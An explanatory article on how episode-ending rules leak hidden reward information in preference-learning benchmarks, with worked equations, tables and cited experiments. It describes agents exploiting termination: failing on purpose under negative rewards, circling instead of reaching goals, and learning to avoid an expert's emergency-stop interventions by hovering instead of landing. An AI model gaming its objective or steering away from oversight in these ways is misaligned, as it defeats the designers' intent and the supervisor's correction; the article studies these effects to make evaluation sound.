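# Reward information leaking through episode termination in preference-learning benchmarks

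## What do episode endings have to do with learning from preferences?

Preference learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, without anyone writing down a numerical score for the task. A person or a program compares two short pieces of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A model fitted to many such choices then supplies the scores the agent trains on. Researchers usually test the method on simulated tasks that already have a score, which they hide from the agent. Many of these tasks end an attempt as soon as the agent fails or succeeds, which can give the agent information about the task that was not in any comparison. A termination leak is information that reaches the agent this way.

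### Agents, rewards and returns

Preference learning builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. The environment, the simulated world around the agent, then returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets.

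A single reward reveals little about the latest action, because, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it may result from a series of earlier ones. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

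Here $R_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps after time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards.

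The formula sums rewards over infinitely many steps, but episodes end. To use the same formula whether or not a task ends, theorists imagine that the agent enters an absorbing state at the end of an episode, which it never leaves and where every reward is zero. Ending an episode is therefore worth zero from then on, which may be better or worse than continuing, depending on the rewards the agent would otherwise have collected.

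### From comparisons to a policy

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where the designer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither specify nor demonstrate, and the paper's method relies on that ability.

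The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, and the system takes short clips, or segments, from the recorded behaviour (one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments). A person watches two segments and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the system discards it. The system then fits a reward model to the judgements collected so far. The model is a neural network that gives each step of behaviour a number, in place of the missing reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of those numbers, the changed policy produces new behaviour, and the process repeats.

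The sum of rewards within a segment is its partial return. To connect partial returns with judgements, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the partial return of a segment under $\hat r$. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment is

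$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)\right]\right)}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference. Equal partial returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' Elo points predicting who wins. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise

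$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[ \mu \log \hat p + (1 - \mu) \log (1 - \hat p) \right]$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment of a pair, and $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose that segment, 0 if they chose the other and ½ after a tie. The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the choice that the person actually made.

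The formula uses only the difference between two partial returns, so many reward functions fit the same judgements equally well. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) accept this and aim to recover a reward function that produces the same preferences, without trying to find the original.

The loop has to keep running because early judgements cover only early behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

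Later work has varied the parts of this loop. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text, instead of a person to compare scenes of a simulated robot arm. It still updates the reward model and policy in turn. Other researchers doubt the formula, because people also care about where a segment leaves the agent, which a partial return does not capture. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) give the example of two segments with the same average distance to a goal. The agent approaches the goal in one and moves away from it in the other, and a human judge would prefer the first. Their formula adds an estimate of the future return from the segment's last state.

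### How a benchmark hides the reward

If a task has no known reward, researchers can judge the trained agent only by watching it. To measure performance numerically, they use standard tasks that come with a reward function and hide that function from the agent. Christiano and colleagues did this with eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of segments, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. In parallel runs, the contractors were replaced by a synthetic oracle, a program that chooses whichever segment has the higher total hidden reward. The researchers scored every agent by the hidden reward and compared it with an agent trained directly on that reward. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained directly on the reward, and agents trained on 1,400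 synthetic comparisons did slightly better.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this procedure into a common benchmark. Their main measure is

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of preference learning}}{\text{average return of reinforcement learning with the true reward}}$$

so that 1 means parity. They considered a flawless oracle unrealistic and added simulated teachers with human failings. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, for example, and another puts more weight on the end of a segment than on its beginning.

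The protocol remains in use. Nabail and colleagues use the true reward to simulate their oracle. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) generate simulated ratings and preferences from the environment's reward, then measure performance by that same reward, which the agent never sees. They also ran a study with eight human participants and cite a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tried on people other than their authors. So for much of the field, the main evidence that a method works is its score on the hidden reward in simulation.

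Hiding the reward leaves the rest of the environment unchanged, including the physics, the starting states and the rule that ends an episode. A high score is good evidence of learning from preferences only if these parts do not reveal the task.

### Termination and truncation

Episodes end for two reasons. Termination happens when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, such as a robot falling over or a car reaching the flag. Truncation is imposed from outside, usually by a time limit that stops the agent from wandering forever and restarts it so that it gathers more varied experience. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, describes a borderline case. If the time limit is part of the task itself, reaching it counts as termination, and the agent should be able to observe how much time remains.

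The difference matters because of how agents learn values. Most algorithms do not wait to see the whole return. They take one step, observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and adjust the old estimate towards a target $y$ that contains another estimate, $\hat v(s')$, the value of the next state. This is bootstrapping. The target takes one of two forms:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after termination} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including truncation} \end{cases}$$

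After termination, the agent is in an absorbing state where it can receive no more reward, so it counts only the reward from the final step. If the episode is truncated instead, the task could have continued, so the agent also counts the discounted value of the next state.

The two targets can differ widely. Suppose that every step earns a reward of 1, that $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that the agent could carry on indefinitely. The value of each state is then $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A step that ends in truncation has the target $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, while a step that ends in termination has the target 1. Both steps earned the same reward, so the gap of 99 comes entirely from the termination flag, the single bit that the environment sets when the agent's state ends the episode.

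For years, much published code got this wrong. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned one "done" signal for both kinds of ending and recorded the cause in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. In July 2022, only one of the top four web search results for tutorials on a standard algorithm handled the two cases correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Since version 0.26, the library has returned a separate signal for each kind of ending.

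Handling time limits correctly changes what agents learn, even when they see the true reward. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps. With the second target applied at the time limit, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) also reports significant improvements with a different algorithm, especially for two simulated bodies that readily reach the time limit.

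Preference learning replaces $r$ in the target with the reward model's output but leaves the termination flag unchanged. The environment still passes the flag directly to the value update, without involving the judge or the reward model, and this is how a termination leak affects learning.

### Three tasks with informative endings

Three standard tasks serve as examples from here on. The table gives their default rules, from Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, *Hopper* and *Mountain Car*.

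| Task | True reward per step | Termination | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +1 | Pole more than 12° from upright, or cart more than 2.4 units from the centre | 500 steps |
| Hopper | +1 while upright, plus forward speed, minus a small cost for large actions | Torso at or below a height of 0.7, or tilted by 0.2 radians or more | 1,000 steps |
| MountainCar | −1 | Car reaches the flag at position 0.5 | 200 steps |

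In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The true reward is the same on every step, however well the agent is balancing the pole. A skilled agent therefore gets a higher total reward than a clumsy one only because its episodes last longer, and the ending rule determines when they stop.

Hopper, the one-legged robot already mentioned, has a torso, thigh, leg and foot, and the agent controls the torque at three joints. Its reward carries more information, since hopping forward earns more than standing still, but a fall still ends the episode by default. The episode also ends if any other state reading leaves a very wide range. The bonus for staying upright needs careful tuning alongside the other rewards. Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a walking robot whose episodes also end with a fall, and 1 worked best. Without a bonus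 the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot and never took a step.

A short episode is a success in MountainCar, unlike in CartPole or Hopper, where it is a failure. The car starts near the bottom of a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the agent has to rock it back and forth to gain height. The episode terminates when the car reaches the top.

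Designers use such rules to speed up training by cutting out stretches in which the outcome is already settled, such as a robot lying on the ground. But someone has to choose the ending condition for each environment by hand. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, warns that these choices are a significant source of information about the reward, and that in CartPole and MountainCar an algorithm needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative. Christiano and colleagues had recognised the danger in 2017 and removed variable-length episodes, those whose length depends on what the agent does, from their experiments. Where such episodes remain, an agent with a high score may have learned the task from preferences, or from an ending rule written by someone who already knew the task.

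## How can an agent learn a task from episode endings alone?

Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and gives every step the same reward, $c$. The rewards therefore contain no information about the task. An agent can still learn to balance a pole from them, because the rule for ending episodes determines how many times the agent collects $c$.

### A constant reward

If an episode terminates after $T$ steps and no reward follows, the return from its first step is a geometric sum:

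$$G = c + \gamma c + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The fraction is positive and grows with $T$. If $c$ is positive, longer episodes have higher returns, so the best policy delays termination the longest. This is the survival incentive. If $c$ is negative, the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can, which is the early-exit incentive. If $c$ is zero, all episodes return zero and the agent has no reason to favour any of them. Only the sign of $c$ matters, because changing its magnitude scales every return equally and doesn't change their order.

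Take CartPole with $\gamma = 0.99$, and compare a clumsy agent that drops the pole after 20 steps with a skilled one that lasts 500. At $c = +1$ their returns are 18.2 and 99.3. At $c = -1$ they are −18.2 and −99.3, and dropping the pole quickly is now the better result. (Bootstrapping at the 500-step time limit raises 99.3 to 100, which does not affect the order.)

The agent can discover this from the values of individual states, without comparing whole episodes. At $c = +1$, a state from which the next step ends the episode has a value of 1, since nothing is added after termination. A state one step earlier has a value of $1 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.99$, the one before that 2.97, and so on, up to 100 for states from which the pole never falls. The value of a state therefore increases with the number of steps left before the fall. Pushing the cart so that the pole tips further leads to a lower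 value than pushing it so that the pole straightens, so the agent learns to straighten it. Both pushes earn the same reward, and their values differ only because of the termination flag. At $c = -1$, all the values change sign and the agent learns to tip the pole over.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolates this effect with two tiny tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or leave for a third state that ends the episode. The tasks differ only in their reward, which is +1 per step in one and −1 in the other. The researchers trained a preference-learning agent 15 times on each. Some runs matched an expert and others did no better than random behaviour. Comparisons of equal-length segments could not reveal the sign of the reward, so each reward model kept its random initial values.

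A constant shift can also change the sign without changing which steps the reward ranks as better. Adding $b$ to the reward of every step adds $b(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, which depends on the episode length $T$. If the absorbing state also received the shift, every episode would gain the same $b/(1-\gamma)$ and the best policy would stay the same. But standard algorithms leave the absorbing state at zero, so a constant shift can change the best policy in tasks with terminal states, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

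The effect can be very large. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) trained agents to balance a double pendulum, a task in which rewards are normally positive and an episode ends when the pendulum falls. When Kobayashi subtracted 10, the highest possible reward for a step, from every reward, the average score on the original reward across 12 runs fell from about 5,500 to 36 with one algorithm and from about 8,660 to 36 with another. Kobayashi writes that the subtraction should in theory leave the best policy unchanged. That is true of tasks that never end, but here an agent could avoid further negative rewards by letting the pendulum fall quickly.

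Kobayashi saw the same thing on a physical robot that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Its reward was always negative, and the episode ended as a failure when any motor drew more than one ampere. When the value after termination was set to zero, as is usual, the robot learned to trip the current limit as fast as possible.

### Rewards that vary but stay positive

A trained reward model assigns different rewards to different steps. If all the rewards are positive, ending an episode early still forfeits reward, so when two episodes are identical until one terminates, the longer one has the higher return. When the behaviour differs, which episode has the higher return depends on the size of the rewards. These examples again use $\gamma = 0.99$.

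| Reward per step | Steps before termination | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 49.7 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16.6 |

An agent that survives for 500 steps at half the reward does much better than one that receives the full reward for 20 steps. At half the reward, the longer-surviving agent pulls ahead at 46 steps. If it received less than about 0.18 per step, even an endless episode would give it a lower return than the short one. Positive rewards therefore favour survival but don't guarantee it. The incentive is strongest when the reward model's outputs are all of similar size and the agent can make episodes many times longer.

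A strong survival incentive can defeat a reward that correctly identifies every good action. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, imagine a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. The reward is $R$ for any action that an expert would take and zero for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect $R$. It can also take a wrong action, then a right one, and keep alternating for ever, which returns

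$$R\,(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \cdots) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is worth $49.7R$, so the agent never finishes. Stalling is the better choice for any discount factor above 0.618.

People who train agents by hand run into this problem too. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied trainers who watch an agent and reward or punish it directly, rather than comparing segments. Trainers tended to give more positive than negative reward. In tasks that end at a goal, an agent can then earn more by going in circles than by reaching the goal, which the paper calls the "positive circuits" problem. A low discount factor prevents this. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent counts only the next reward, so episode length is irrelevant. Earlier systems for learning from human reward had used unusually low values, often 0.7 or 0.75, and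 Knox and Stone argue that the positive circuits problem justifies that choice. When a programmed function supplies the reward, researchers seldom go below 0.9, and at those values episode length matters a great deal.

### Endings that mean failure, success or either

Whether a given sign helps depends on what the designer's ending rule marks.

| An episode ends on | Example | Positive reward per step | Negative reward per step |
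|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | CartPole, Hopper | Helps: the agent avoids failing | Harms: the agent fails as fast as it can |
| Success | MountainCar | Harms: the agent avoids the goal | Helps: the agent heads for the goal |
| Either | A maze with a goal and lava | Harms: the agent avoids the lava but also the goal | Unreliable: the agent takes the quickest ending |

As part of a study of imitation learning, Jena and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, which are simple worlds made of square tiles. Every task required the agent to reach some ending. They replaced the learned reward with a constant, either +0.69 or −0.69 per step, then trained three agents for each condition and recorded 20 test episodes from each.

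| Gridworld | What ends the episode | Success at +0.69 | Success at −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal, which is behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, of which only the red one counts | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, though the task is to open the red one first | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 65% |

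The constant positive reward failed in every environment, as the survival incentive predicts. The constant negative reward solved the empty room perfectly, although nothing in the reward pointed to the goal. It failed completely in RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end an episode is to go straight to the blue door. In GoToDoor, the agent went to the nearest door, which Jena and colleagues note is the red one a quarter of the time. In DoorKey, the only early ending is a success, so the negative sign was right, but the agent still failed in three episodes out of four. It had to pick up a key and unlock a door before it could reach that ending, and a constant reward doesn't guide the agent toward either step.

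The leak also works when the agent sees only images. Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, removed expert demonstrations from the training of a reward network, which left it giving the same negative reward to every image. Agents trained on that reward quickly learned to reach goals in several mazes, while a standard algorithm that did use the demonstrations failed. The agents trained on the constant reward learned nothing in a maze with lava. In theory, the sign of a constant reward determines which policy is best, but an algorithm may still fail to find that policy. Dsouza also tried several rewards fixed at a constant from the start, and these did not work, possibly because images are hard to learn from, or because of the choice of discount factor or too little tuning.

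### Do CartPole and MountainCar reduce to one bit?

According to the documentation of the imitation library, CartPole and MountainCar need only the sign of the reward, a single bit. This is exactly right for the reward model. The true reward in CartPole is +1 on every step, so any positive constant is a positive multiple of it, and an agent that trains on that constant is doing ordinary reinforcement learning on the true task. The same holds for any negative constant in MountainCar, where the true reward is −1 on every step, so preferences can add nothing useful beyond the sign in either environment.

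The agent still has to find a good policy, which is much harder in MountainCar than in CartPole. Early CartPole episodes all end in a fall, but some last longer than others, so the agent can start learning immediately. In MountainCar, the agent must first reach the flag on the hilltop. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of −1 per step, reaching the flag in 120 steps gives a return of −70.1, while never reaching it gives −100. But until the car has reached the flag once, every episode consists of 200 identical penalties, so the agent has no evidence that a better outcome exists.

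That first success can take a long time. *Generative Adversarial Imagination for Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a random policy takes more than 5,000 actions, or 25 full episodes, between informative signals. In *DQN with model-based exploration* (2019), a deep Q-network (a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action) took at least 100 episodes to start improving, and in one run it never did. A Monte Carlo policy gradient, which learns from the returns of complete episodes, failed in every run. *Deep Q-learning* (2022) tested changes to the learning rule that made training more stable. The modified agents levelled off sooner but did not start improving any earlier than the original, because the changes did not affect how they explored.

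All these agents trained on the true reward, so they had the correct sign from the start. A preference-learning agent could likewise have a perfect reward model and still score −200 on MountainCar, the score for never reaching the flag. A MountainCar score, whether low or high, is weak evidence of how much the reward model learned.

How easily an agent finds the goal depends on how it explores. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) reports that a random policy reached the goal in 72% of episodes when it pushed at full force and held each push for ten steps. The car needs sustained pushes to rock out of the valley, and an agent that picks a new direction at every step rarely produces them. The test was also easier than the standard task in one respect, because its episodes ran for more than 200 steps.

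The right sign also helps somewhat with the search. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier result that a constant shift is equivalent to starting with optimistic or pessimistic value estimates. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each step gives a reward of −1. Every action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, so untried actions look better and the agent moves on to them. If the reward is positive instead, the agent tends to repeat what it has already done.

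Hopper's true reward can't be reduced to one bit, because it also increases with forward speed. With a positive constant reward, the robot learns to stay upright, and standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points from the upright bonus alone. Dsouza cites an earlier experiment in which a constant reward of 0.5 reached about that score. To score much higher, the agent has to learn to hop forward, but the ending rule contains no information about direction or speed.

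### Staying alive in Atari games

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) met the same problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, which tested how well agents play when their only reward is curiosity, a reward they give themselves for reaching situations they cannot predict. The researchers recognised that the end-of-episode signal could distort the results. They point out that in some Atari games, an agent can get a high score from a reward of +1 for every step it is alive and 0 when it dies. Their example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks and loses a life by missing the ball. To stay alive, an agent must keep hitting the ball, which also breaks bricks and earns points. If the reward for each step were negative, the agent would try to end the game as quickly as possible.

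Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end signal from their experiments, which covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Death became an ordinary transition to the start of a new game, and the agent still counted the rewards that came after it. The agents still avoided dying, because a new game returned them to scenes they had seen many times and could predict well, so the curiosity reward there was low. This motive came from the curiosity reward itself, which the researchers wanted to study. Even without the end signal, agents with one version of the curiosity reward outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games.

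### When an expert ends the episode

A supervisor can also end an episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from an emergency stop, which an expert presses when the agent does something unacceptable. The agent does not see the true reward. It starts from a prior policy, trained to imitate the expert, and receives −1 when the expert intervenes and 0 otherwise. The objective also penalises the agent for moving away from the prior policy.

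A policy trained on the true reward simulated the expert. By default, it intervened whenever the agent's action was worse than its own best action by more than a set margin. The rule for stopping an episode therefore depended on the hidden reward.

In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent to land a spacecraft on a pad in Lunar Lander. They set the intervention reward to zero but still terminated the episode at every intervention. The training curves show that the agent learned to avoid interventions and that its rate of successful landings collapsed, even though it should have stayed close to its prior policy because interventions carried no penalty. The study generally trained agents for 2.5 million steps, with the policy frozen for the first 200,000, and typically repeated each experiment five to ten times.

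The formula alone doesn't explain this, because it gives no incentive in either direction when $c$ is zero. But the agent was maximising other rewards as well as the intervention reward. Pronovost and colleagues explain that it cannot collect those other rewards once the episode has ended, and that this loss outweighs everything else. The agent used a version of soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of actions.

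Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) showed in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that this bonus can reverse the sign of a reward. They placed an agent on a chain of five positions, with a penalty of 0.05 per step until it reached the far end. Early in training, the entropy bonus was worth about 0.14 per step, which turned the penalty into a net reward of 0.09. With the weight of the bonus held fixed, the agent made hardly any progress in nine runs. It learned the task well when the researchers left the bonus out of its value estimates. In a harder task, a two-legged robot did the splits and stayed in place, which kept it from falling and let it collect the bonus until the time limit. A bonus of this kind could explain the avoidance in Lunar Lander, although Pronovost and colleagues did not test it separately. Because of such bonuses, a reward of zero is not neutral for every algorithm.

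The collapse in landings shows that a termination leak does not always raise the score. An agent can avoid interventions by landing well or by staying away from the ground. In a related test, the expert intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and agents trained purely to avoid interventions learned to keep away from it. An agent can learn from an ending rule only the distinctions that the rule makes, and this one did not distinguish landing from hovering.

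Pronovost and colleagues solved the problem by recording each intervention as a truncation. For a step on which the expert intervenes ($e = 1$), the learning target changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma\, \hat v(s')$. The episode still stops, but the only penalty for an intervention is now the one the designer chose. With this change and the penalty of −1 restored, the method succeeded in 99% of episodes in one test, compared with 62% for agents trained only to avoid interventions.

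## Why can comparisons of equal-length clips leave the reward's sign open?

The sign of a constant reward determines whether an agent prolongs its episodes or cuts them short. A reward model learns from comparisons, but these don't determine the sign if the two segments in every pair have the same length. Such comparisons can show that one step is better than another, but not whether either is better than no step at all.

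### The constant cancels

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a short proof. Take a reward function $r$ and a second function that is higher by a constant $c$ on every step. If a segment of $n$ steps has the partial return $R(\sigma)$ under the first function, it has $R(\sigma) + nc$ under the second. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two segments:

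$$\left[R(\sigma^1) + nc\right] - \left[R(\sigma^2) + nc\right] = R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2)$$

The constant cancels, so both functions predict every preference with the same probability and have the same loss on any set of comparisons. Discounting within the segment doesn't change this, because both segments still gain the same amount.

Collecting more comparisons does not help. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons, covering every possible pair of segments, would suffice to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original. The partial-return model is not identifiable in tasks where episodes can differ in length. Knowing how strongly a person prefers one option does not help either. The method in *ResponseRank* (2025) learns the strength of each preference but still recovers the underlying scores only up to an added constant.

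The comparisons establish which steps are better, since multiplying the reward by −1 would reverse every prediction, but they don't determine the reward's zero point. The table shows the effect of a +2 shift per step, without discounting, in a task where the true reward is −1 per step and an agent can reach the goal in 3 steps or in 10.

| Reward | Goal in 3 steps | Goal in 10 steps | Better choice |
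|---|---|---|---|
| Original, episode ends at the goal | −3 | −10 | 3 steps |
| Shifted, episode ends at the goal | +3 | +10 | 10 steps |
| Shifted, every episode lasts 10 steps | +17 | +10 | 3 steps |

In the last row, the agent that arrives early stays in the environment for seven more steps. Each of those steps originally had zero reward, so it is worth 2 after the shift, and the total is $3 + 14 = 17$. The quick route leads by 7, as it did before the shift.

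Every two-step segment from this task returns −2 under the original reward and +2 under the shifted one, so any two such segments tie under both rewards. The same happens in CartPole and MountainCar, where the true reward is constant and a synthetic oracle comparing equal-length segments can only report ties. A reward model can fit those ties perfectly by assigning every step the same reward, whether positive, negative or zero. An agent needs only the correct sign of the reward to learn these two tasks, but the comparisons don't determine that sign.

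The missing constant is harmless in some other uses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences in scores matter when a reward model rates a language model's answers. Each answer gets a single score, so adding a constant shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their order.

Comparisons of single steps also leave the discount factor open. Knox and colleagues point out that it has no effect on the partial return of a one-step segment, so no number of such comparisons can reveal it, and the researcher has to choose it.

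### What sets the zero point in practice

An agent needs specific reward values to train on, so something other than the comparisons has to set the zero point. Suppose comparisons of a hopping robot show that standing is worth 1 more per step than stumbling, and hopping 1 more than standing. All three rows below fit those comparisons equally well.

| Stumbling | Standing | Hopping | Best choice if a fall ends the episode |
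|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay up, even by stumbling |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | Hop, but fall if stumbling is the only alternative |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | Fall at once |

In the middle row, a robot that could eventually learn to hop starts out stumbling, and at that stage it gains by falling.

With no other constraint, the zero point depends on the reward model's random initial weights. A neural network usually adds the same number, called the bias, to its output for every step. The bias cancels in the comparison formula, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is exactly zero, and training leaves it at its initial value. Changes in the other weights may still raise or lower the average reward, but the loss does not direct those changes towards the correct zero. The preference learner that Freire and colleagues tested on two ten-step tasks succeeded or failed for this reason.

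Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". They trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, normalised each one separately and averaged the results. According to Knox and colleagues, the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions also used normalisation.

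Normalising sets the average step's reward to zero. In the robot example, this gives the middle row, apart from a change of scale, if the three kinds of behaviour are equally common. Whether a step's reward is positive then depends on which behaviour is averaged. If the code averages over recent behaviour and the robot stops stumbling, zero moves to the average of standing and hopping, and standing drops from 0 to −0.5. A robot that has learned to stand but not to hop would now do better by falling, although no judgement about standing has changed. This could not change which policy was best in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, because they had removed variable-length episodes.

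Another choice is to pass the output through tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Knox and colleagues give PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, as an example. The range limits how far the outputs can shift but doesn't determine the shift. For example, outputs between −0.2 and 0.2 could all rise by 0.5 and still fit. If the judgements are consistent, however, the loss keeps falling as the gap between good and bad steps widens. This pushes the outputs for the best steps towards 1 and those for the worst towards −1, so zero ends up somewhere between them. If a task produces only ties, the loss doesn't push the outputs apart in this way.

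L2 regularisation adds a penalty on squared values to the loss. Knox and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hejna and Sadigh that used it. If the penalty applies to the rewards themselves, it is smallest when they average zero, so it selects much the same zero point as normalisation. A penalty on the network's weights pulls the bias towards zero but may not centre the rewards exactly. Christiano and colleagues also used L2 regularisation, adjusting its strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

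In a task like CartPole, centring the rewards leaves every step at roughly zero, which removes the survival incentive the agent needs. Dividing by a very small standard deviation then magnifies the remaining random variation in the model's output.

None of these choices uses information about whether the person wants an episode to continue. Knox and colleagues complain that the papers adopting them do not discuss the underlying assumptions about the person's aims.

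### Segments that run past the ending

To get the missing information from comparisons, Knox and colleagues fix the reward in the absorbing state at zero and let some segments run into it. A three-step segment might reach the goal on its first step and spend the other two in the absorbing state. Both segments in the pair still have three steps, but a constant shift now applies only to the steps before the ending. If the two segments have $m_1$ and $m_2$ such steps, the shift changes the difference in their partial returns by

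$$c\,(m_1 - m_2)$$

which is zero only when $m_1$ and $m_2$ are equal.

Suppose one segment reaches the goal on its first step and another is still travelling after three. At −1 per step, their partial returns are −1 and −3, and the formula gives an 88% probability that a person will prefer the first. At +1 per step, the returns are 1 and 3, and the probability falls to 12%. A preference between these two segments is therefore evidence about the reward's sign.

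The researchers came to this remedy after a failure. They had recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to compare three-step segments of a van driving on a 10-by-10 grid. A move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Participants learned these values as sums of money before they compared segments. After excluding those who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

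They collected these in two stages. In the 1,437 preferences from the first stage, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before an ending. A reward function fitted to their partial returns led to worse driving than random moves. The researchers suspected that they could not tell from any pair whether an extra move was a gain or a loss. For the second stage, they took segments that ended on the third step, removed the first one or two steps, and filled the gap with time in the absorbing state. Participants compared each shortened segment with its original, in effect judging whether reaching the same ending sooner was better. Other new pairs matched a segment that reached an ending with one that did not.

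The next table gives the results on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. The last column is for a learner based on regret, an alternative to partial return.

| Preferences used for fitting | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | −12.7 | 0.999 |
| Both stages, without segments that end early | −12.7 | 0.999 |
| Both stages in full | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

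The middle row isolates the cause by leaving out only the new pairs containing a segment that ends early. The partial-return learner then does as badly as before.

A score of −12.7 is almost 13 times as far below random driving as the best policy is above it. A van that moves at random eventually hits a sheep or finds the destination, which stops the losses, but a van that avoids both keeps losing reward. At the discount factor of 0.999 used in the evaluation, driving forever at −1 per step gives a return of −1,000. A modest shift in the reward can produce this behaviour. Adding 1.1 to every step raises the reward for ordinary road from −1 to 0.1, so driving forever returns 100, while entering the destination returns only 51.1.

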